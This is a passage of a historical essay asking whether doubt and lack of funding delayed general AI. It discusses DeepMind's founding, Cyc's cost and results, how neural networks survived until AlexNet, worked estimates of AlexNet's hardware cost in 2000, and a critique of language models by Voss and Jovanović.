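Legg met Demis Hassabis, another researcher at University College London, in 2009. The next year they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. According to *lessons from shane legg*, Buteau's collection of Legg's remarks, Legg told a TED conference in 2023 that the first business plan was to "build the world's first artificial general intelligence". He also remembered being "a little bit skeptical".

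DeepMind's first backers came from outside academic AI. They included Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor who had also given money to the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and Elon Musk also invested. DeepMind therefore needed only a few rich people who already took general AI seriously, and didn't have to persuade a panel of specialists that its plan was respectable. By 2010, the small community around AGI and the Singularity Institute had brought some of these people together. Google bought the company in 2014.

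An interest in general AI helped applicants at DeepMind, though it might have counted against them at another employer. Legg routinely raised AGI with job applicants, including how soon it might come and how dangerous it might be, to "see how they react to it." He told TIME that many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to know whether applicants were comfortable thinking well beyond current technology. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future.

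Few of the people who joined needed to share that interest, though, and a researcher could spend years on narrow problems even at a company founded to build general AI. By 2023 Legg had started an internal AGI community with about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff. He told Patel that the company also had people working on weather forecasting, fusion reactors and satellite images of deforestation. He did not think that AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was likely to lead to AGI.

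DeepMind is good evidence that people could pursue general AI without the usual grants and faculty appointments, but weaker evidence of stigma around 2000. Legg spent most of the 2000s at universities working on the subject he wanted, and neither TIME's account nor his own recollections mention an academic job he lost because of it. He also trained at universities, and he and Hassabis met through their university posts. The colleagues who once walked away and later asked DeepMind for jobs either didn't hold their objections very deeply or changed their minds when they saw results.

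### Which records would settle it?

The Computing Research Association surveys North American computing departments every year and counts new doctorates by specialty, along with the kinds of job the graduates take. But its tables treat AI as a single specialty, grouping a thesis on a complete artificial mind with one on sorting email. The AI total could therefore rise or fall without a matching change in general AI.

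Someone could go further by reading the abstracts of all AI dissertations from about 1995 to 2005, picking out those that aimed at general intelligence, and finding out where their authors were working ten years later. The fairest comparison would be with students who had the same supervisors and worked on narrower topics. Numbers would be a problem. Suppose that half of the narrow AI graduates got academic jobs but only 30% of the others did. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference, the study would need about

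(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

people in each group. Only about 40 researchers of any age attended the 2006 AGI workshop, so the study would have to include students of cognitive architectures as well.

It would also miss everyone who dropped the idea before choosing a thesis. The best record of those people may be their graduate school application essays. If many applicants in the 1990s wanted to build thinking machines and then wrote theses on data mining, something changed their minds after they arrived. Rejected papers and grant proposals, with the reviewers' comments, could help show whether it was ridicule, money or the difficulty of the problem. Few departments are likely to have kept application essays for 25 years, so interviews may be needed instead, and they would have to include people who left research altogether.

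## Did the shortage of money and people delay general AI?

Anyone who blames doubt for holding up general AI has to defend three premises:

1. General AI was within reach of a larger effort.
2. Doubt, more than difficulty, kept the effort small.
3. More people and money would have found a working method sooner.

The argument holds only if all of them are true. For instance, if the computers of 2000 were too weak for any method to succeed, having more people working on the problem would have made no difference. The argument can't be tested directly, but the histories of Cyc and neural networks come fairly close to a test. Cyc aimed at general AI and had support for decades. Neural networks led to today's systems after years in which few researchers took them seriously.

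### Cyc and its 2,000 person-years

Doug Lenat wanted to give a program, Cyc, the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his staff entered by hand: people have to be awake to eat, nobody can remember something that hasn't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books leave such things out because every reader knows them. Cyc combined these statements to reach conclusions that nobody had entered. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, it could infer that people stop subscribing to magazines after they die.

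Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Lenat expected it to take about 2,000 person-years to type an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into Cyc. Lenat expected that Cyc could then use this knowledge to learn everything else from books and newspapers.

Haigh also writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, the industrial consortium that housed Cyc. Lenat's own estimate makes this hard to believe. In his 1995 article *CYC*, he put all the work since 1984 at "a person-century of effort", which averages about nine people at a time and would have taken 400 researchers only three months. Hiltzik (2001), who visited for the *Los Angeles Times*, found "a small band of engineers and programmers".

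Haigh's figures probably describe the whole of MCC, which had about 400 people. Dividing $500 million among 400 people over ten years gives $125,000 per person per year, a believable cost for a research organization. At that rate, Cyc's 100 person-years would have cost $12.5 million.

Cyc became an independent company, Cycorp, in 1994 and won its first substantial government contract in 1996. Government agencies then provided about half its revenue. The rest came from companies, mostly for software that helped people get information from several databases at once. Much like Goertzel and Voss, Lenat was therefore selling narrow AI to pay for general AI.

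At least two of the applications used common sense, though both were still search tools for specialists. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one that looked for insider trading. It found from an organization chart that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and inferred that they knew each other. The other helped doctors find patients for medical studies and showed the reasoning behind each choice.

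According to Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Cyc accumulated 30 million rules over 40 years, at a cost of $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That was as much work as Lenat had originally asked for, but Cyc still could not educate itself by reading. Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence.

Cyc is the best evidence against the premise that more people and money would have found a working method, because in its case they mostly produced more rules. But Lenat's staff spread the work over 40 years, and he might have learned more from a concentrated effort in the 1980s. Liu also complains that Cycorp was secretive and insular. If more outsiders had been able to test Cyc, they might have shown much earlier that the plan wasn't working, and freed its staff to try something else.

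Lenat thought general AI was late. In a 2008 article for *AI Magazine*, based on a 2006 talk, he listed ten things he believed had delayed it. He did not conclude that Cyc was one of them, and he worked on Cyc until he died in 2023.

### How neural networks survived

Little of the AI funding in the 1980s went to neural network research. Elaine Rich's popular 1983 textbook covered neural networks in two sentences. She wrote that many people had tried to build learning programs from random networks and that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Students who learned AI from such books could finish a degree without training a network.

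Research continued in psychology and engineering departments and at Bell Labs. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make the 1986 training method famous, was then a young professor at Carnegie Mellon. He soon left for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the "Star Wars" missile defense program. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Hinton and a changing group of collaborators made Canada the center of deep learning.

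After the early success with handwritten numbers, progress slowed. Hinton later told Communications of the ACM that computers had been too slow and that there had been too little labeled data (examples that come with the right answer, such as a photograph marked "dog"). By 2008 many researchers had moved to methods with more elegant mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, recalled in Communications of the ACM an inside joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at the field's own main conference, whose name began with "Neural Information".

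In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which pays scientists from different universities to meet and work together, began funding a program on neural computation led by Hinton. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio took part. The funding was a small fraction of what DARPA was spending on CALO in the same years, but it gave a scattered group of researchers a reason to keep meeting.

Vision researchers were slow to accept neural networks even then. In the new introduction to a reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. The reviewers objected that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such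 systems by hand.

AlexNet changed their minds in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in a contest in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs. Its basic design and training method came from the 1980s. The newer ideas included a simpler rule for each unit's output, which is the unit's input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this made training several times faster. They also switched off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, so that no unit would depend too heavily on particular others.

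Malik, who had been one of the skeptics, remembered telling Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world pictures they used themselves. He liked to think this conversation helped inspire AlexNet. Skeptics and believers then tested the method on other problems, and within a year or two they found that it worked there too. Other researchers applied neural networks to translation, which led to "attention", a way for a network to give more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next one. Attention is central to today's language models. Machine translation, which had lost its American funding in 1966, turned out to be one of the more useful problems for general AI.

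This history complicates the premise that doubt kept the effort small. The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper doubted neural networks, not general AI, which the paper did not attempt. For a long time they had some reason to, since the networks kept doing worse than other methods on the problems vision researchers cared about. Much of the doubt arose because the problems were hard. It did harm when it outlasted the evidence, because people stopped checking whether neural networks worked better on faster computers.

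### What would AlexNet have cost in 2000?

The calculation in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gives a good estimate of the work involved. Processing one picture took about a billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition. Correcting the network afterward took about twice as much work again. Krizhevsky ran 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures, so the number of operations was

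10⁹ × 3 × 2 × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷.

He did this in five to six days on two graphics cards designed for video games, which sold for about $500 each. If the rest of the computer cost $1,500, which is a guess, the equipment cost about $2,500 in total.

For 2000 there is an unusually good price to compare. Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards (2000), in *92 cents/MFlops/s, Ultra-large-scale Neural-network Training on a PIII Cluster*, described a machine that they had built at the Australian National University from ordinary PC processors in order to train large neural networks. It cost $150,913 and performed 163.3 billion operations a second while training. At that speed AlexNet would have taken

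(6.5 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (1.633 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 million seconds,

or 46 days. Matching Krizhevsky's time would have taken more than eight of these machines, at a cost of about $1.3 million. Computing of this kind therefore became about 500 times cheaper in 12 years.

In the early 1990s it would have been far too expensive. When the University of Kentucky announced a cheap supercomputer, it put the price a decade earlier at about $1 million for every billion operations a second. The table applies all these prices to AlexNet and to a very large model of 2022. For the larger model it uses 8 × 10²³ operations, the top of the trend that *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found for the biggest systems.

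| Training run | Hardware cost, early 1990s | Hardware cost, 2000 | Hardware cost, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, in 5.5 days | $1.4 billion | $1.3 million | $2,500 |
| A very large 2022 model, in one year | $25 trillion | $23 billion | $46 million |

The real costs would have been higher than the table shows, because it leaves out electricity and staff, and its figures are based on any number of computers working together without delays. Krizhevsky's program adjusted its 60 million numbers about 840,000 times. Those numbers take up 240 megabytes, which an ordinary office network in 2000 needed about 19 seconds to send. Sending all of them once per adjustment would have taken six months, so engineers would have needed a better way to divide the work.

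Still, a funder in 2000 could have afforded AlexNet. DARPA's first award for CALO was $22 million, about 17 times the $1.3 million listed for AlexNet in the table. Google was willing to pay for that much computing when it believed in the method. By 2007, according to Epoch AI, two of its language models had each used more computation than AlexNet would. Both worked by counting sequences of words, much as Jelinek's group had done at IBM, and one ran on 1,500 machines.

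Most machine learning researchers used far less computation. Sevilla and colleagues collected 19 important systems from before 2010 and found that the computation used in training had doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips. By 2010 the trend had reached only about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. AlexNet used about 3,000 times as many in 2012, a level researchers would not have reached until about 2031 at the old pace. The sample is small, but AlexNet was trained on two $500 graphics cards, so a shortage of money can hardly have been the reason researchers were still using so much less.

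In 2000, a lack of suitable pictures was a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. Aberdeen and colleagues had 9 million training examples, but these were images of printed Japanese characters. The best-known collection of handwritten digits had 60,000 training images, and vision researchers later dismissed it as a toy. Nobody had anything like ImageNet, the collection AlexNet learned from. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton began assembling it in the late 2000s, despite a lot of skepticism from people Li knew, and gathered 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. The team took the pictures from the Web, where people had begun uploading huge numbers of photographs, and hired workers through an online marketplace to label them.

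The labeling would have been affordable. If three people had each spent ten seconds on every one of AlexNet's 1.2 million pictures, the work would have taken 10,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $10 an hour. Finding the photographs in 2000 would have been much harder. Text was easier to find, since the Web already had more than a billion pages, but the language models that learn from so much text need far more computation than AlexNet did.

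The premise that general AI was within reach in 2000 therefore looks wrong, at least by the route researchers eventually took. At 2000 prices, the hardware for the large 2022 model would have cost $23 billion, nearly eight times DARPA's whole budget even in 2006. A larger effort could instead have reached AlexNet in the following decade, and the work that followed it could have started earlier.

### Would extra money have gone to neural networks?

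A large new AI program around 2000 would probably have funded researchers the field already respected, few of whom worked on neural networks. This happened in the 1980s, when fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project brought AI more money than it had ever received, and most of it went to symbolic methods.

Haigh argues that AI became more varied after the boom, because "loss of faith in formerly dominant approaches created space for new ideas". Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Other researchers tried genetic algorithms, which make many versions of a solution, combine the best ones and repeat the process. Judea Pearl's work on probability spread through the field. Another large increase in funding in the early 1990s might have kept many of these researchers working on expert systems.

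But Haigh is describing a loss of faith, which is different from the loss of money that happened at the same time. Neural networks did not need a shortage of money to revive. Hinton and his colleagues published their famous paper in 1986, at the height of the boom, and Bell Labs, which had a rich parent company, paid for the check reader. A funder who deliberately backed unpopular ideas could have supported the same variety of research without a shortage.

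Goertzel also saw the lack of funding as only one cause. In a 2012 reply to an essay by the physicist David Deutsch, he gave three reasons why nobody had built AGI: weak hardware, very little funding, and the difficulty of getting many complicated components to work together. More money could have helped with the components but could not have done much about the hardware, because the computer industry was already spending enormous sums on faster chips. The AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 seem to have thought similarly, since even the prospect of $100 billion a year in funding moved their forecasts by only a few years.

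Neural network research, however, was also short of people. Malik names only four "true believers" who persisted through the 1990s and 2000s: Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They had students and collaborators, but there were so few groups that a handful more could have made a real difference. AlexNet's rule for computing a unit's output takes one line of code, and anyone could have tried it on a computer from 2000. With ten times as many people experimenting, somebody might well have noticed its advantages sooner.

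Some money for general AI might have reached researchers who later advanced neural networks. Schmidhuber wrote two chapters of the first AGI book, and his institute in Lugano was among the first to train neural networks on graphics cards. Epoch AI lists one of its networks from 2011, which was trained on four graphics cards with about a twenty-fifth of AlexNet's computation. A program in 2000 that divided its money among all the book's contributors would have supported his group along with a dozen unsuccessful designs.

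A well-funded group that believed in neural networks could perhaps have matched AlexNet by 2007, about five years early. If the price of computing fell steadily between 2000 and 2012, AlexNet's hardware would have cost less than $60,000 by 2006, which an ordinary research grant could cover. Photo-sharing sites and online labor markets also existed by then. A much earlier attempt would have lacked enough photographs.

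The later steps are harder to judge. By 2012 the hardware for the large 2022 model would have cost tens of millions of dollars, which Google could easily have paid, but nobody knew how to design such a model. The transformer, the design that most language models use, appeared in 2017. More researchers might have found it sooner, but they would still have had to learn by trying larger and larger networks, and each attempt had to wait until somebody could afford it. It seems plausible that the shortage caused a delay of several years, but not of several decades.

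### Are today's methods a detour?

All of this assumes that neural networks were the right method to support, which Peter Voss disputes. He and Jovanović argued in 2023 that statistical systems such as ChatGPT were "extremely unlikely" to grow into AGI, even with improvements. If Voss and Jovanović are right, doubt about neural networks did little to delay general AI, and the neglect of cognitive architectures is still delaying it.

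Voss and Jovanović gave two main reasons. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so in their view the models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning". The models also do nearly all their learning before anyone uses them, whereas a person keeps learning on the job. Retraining a network on something new can damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that can read numbers may get much worse at it after training only on letters. They wanted systems that form concepts, learn continuously from a few examples, and monitor their own thinking.

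The argument about reasoning has not held up. By late 2026, systems built on language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked every step of some of the proofs. The systems could also finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They train partly by predicting words and partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Voss and Jovanović's argument covers the trial and error too, because they counted it among the statistical methods they expected to fall short.

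Their point about learning on the job is stronger. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while people use it. It can keep notes and reread them later, which is enough for many tasks, but an employee who remembered last month only through notes would struggle in some jobs. Language models also still state false things with confidence, so the demand for reliability remains reasonable. Both limitations are serious for any candidate for general AI.

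Even with their gaps, neural networks would be a detour only if some other route were shorter, and no cognitive architecture has come close to what language models can do. Voss and Jovanović admitted that none had shown enough commercial promise to attract much money. They blamed designs that were too modular and inefficient and lacked a deep theory of learning, so the research was at fault as well as its funding. Voss also had a company developing a rival approach.

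They did think language models could be somewhat useful as a source of the general knowledge that a future AGI would need. Lenat's staff had spent 40 years typing that kind of knowledge into Cyc. Even if Voss is right about the final design, neural networks will have supplied one of the parts that general AI researchers had found hardest to build.
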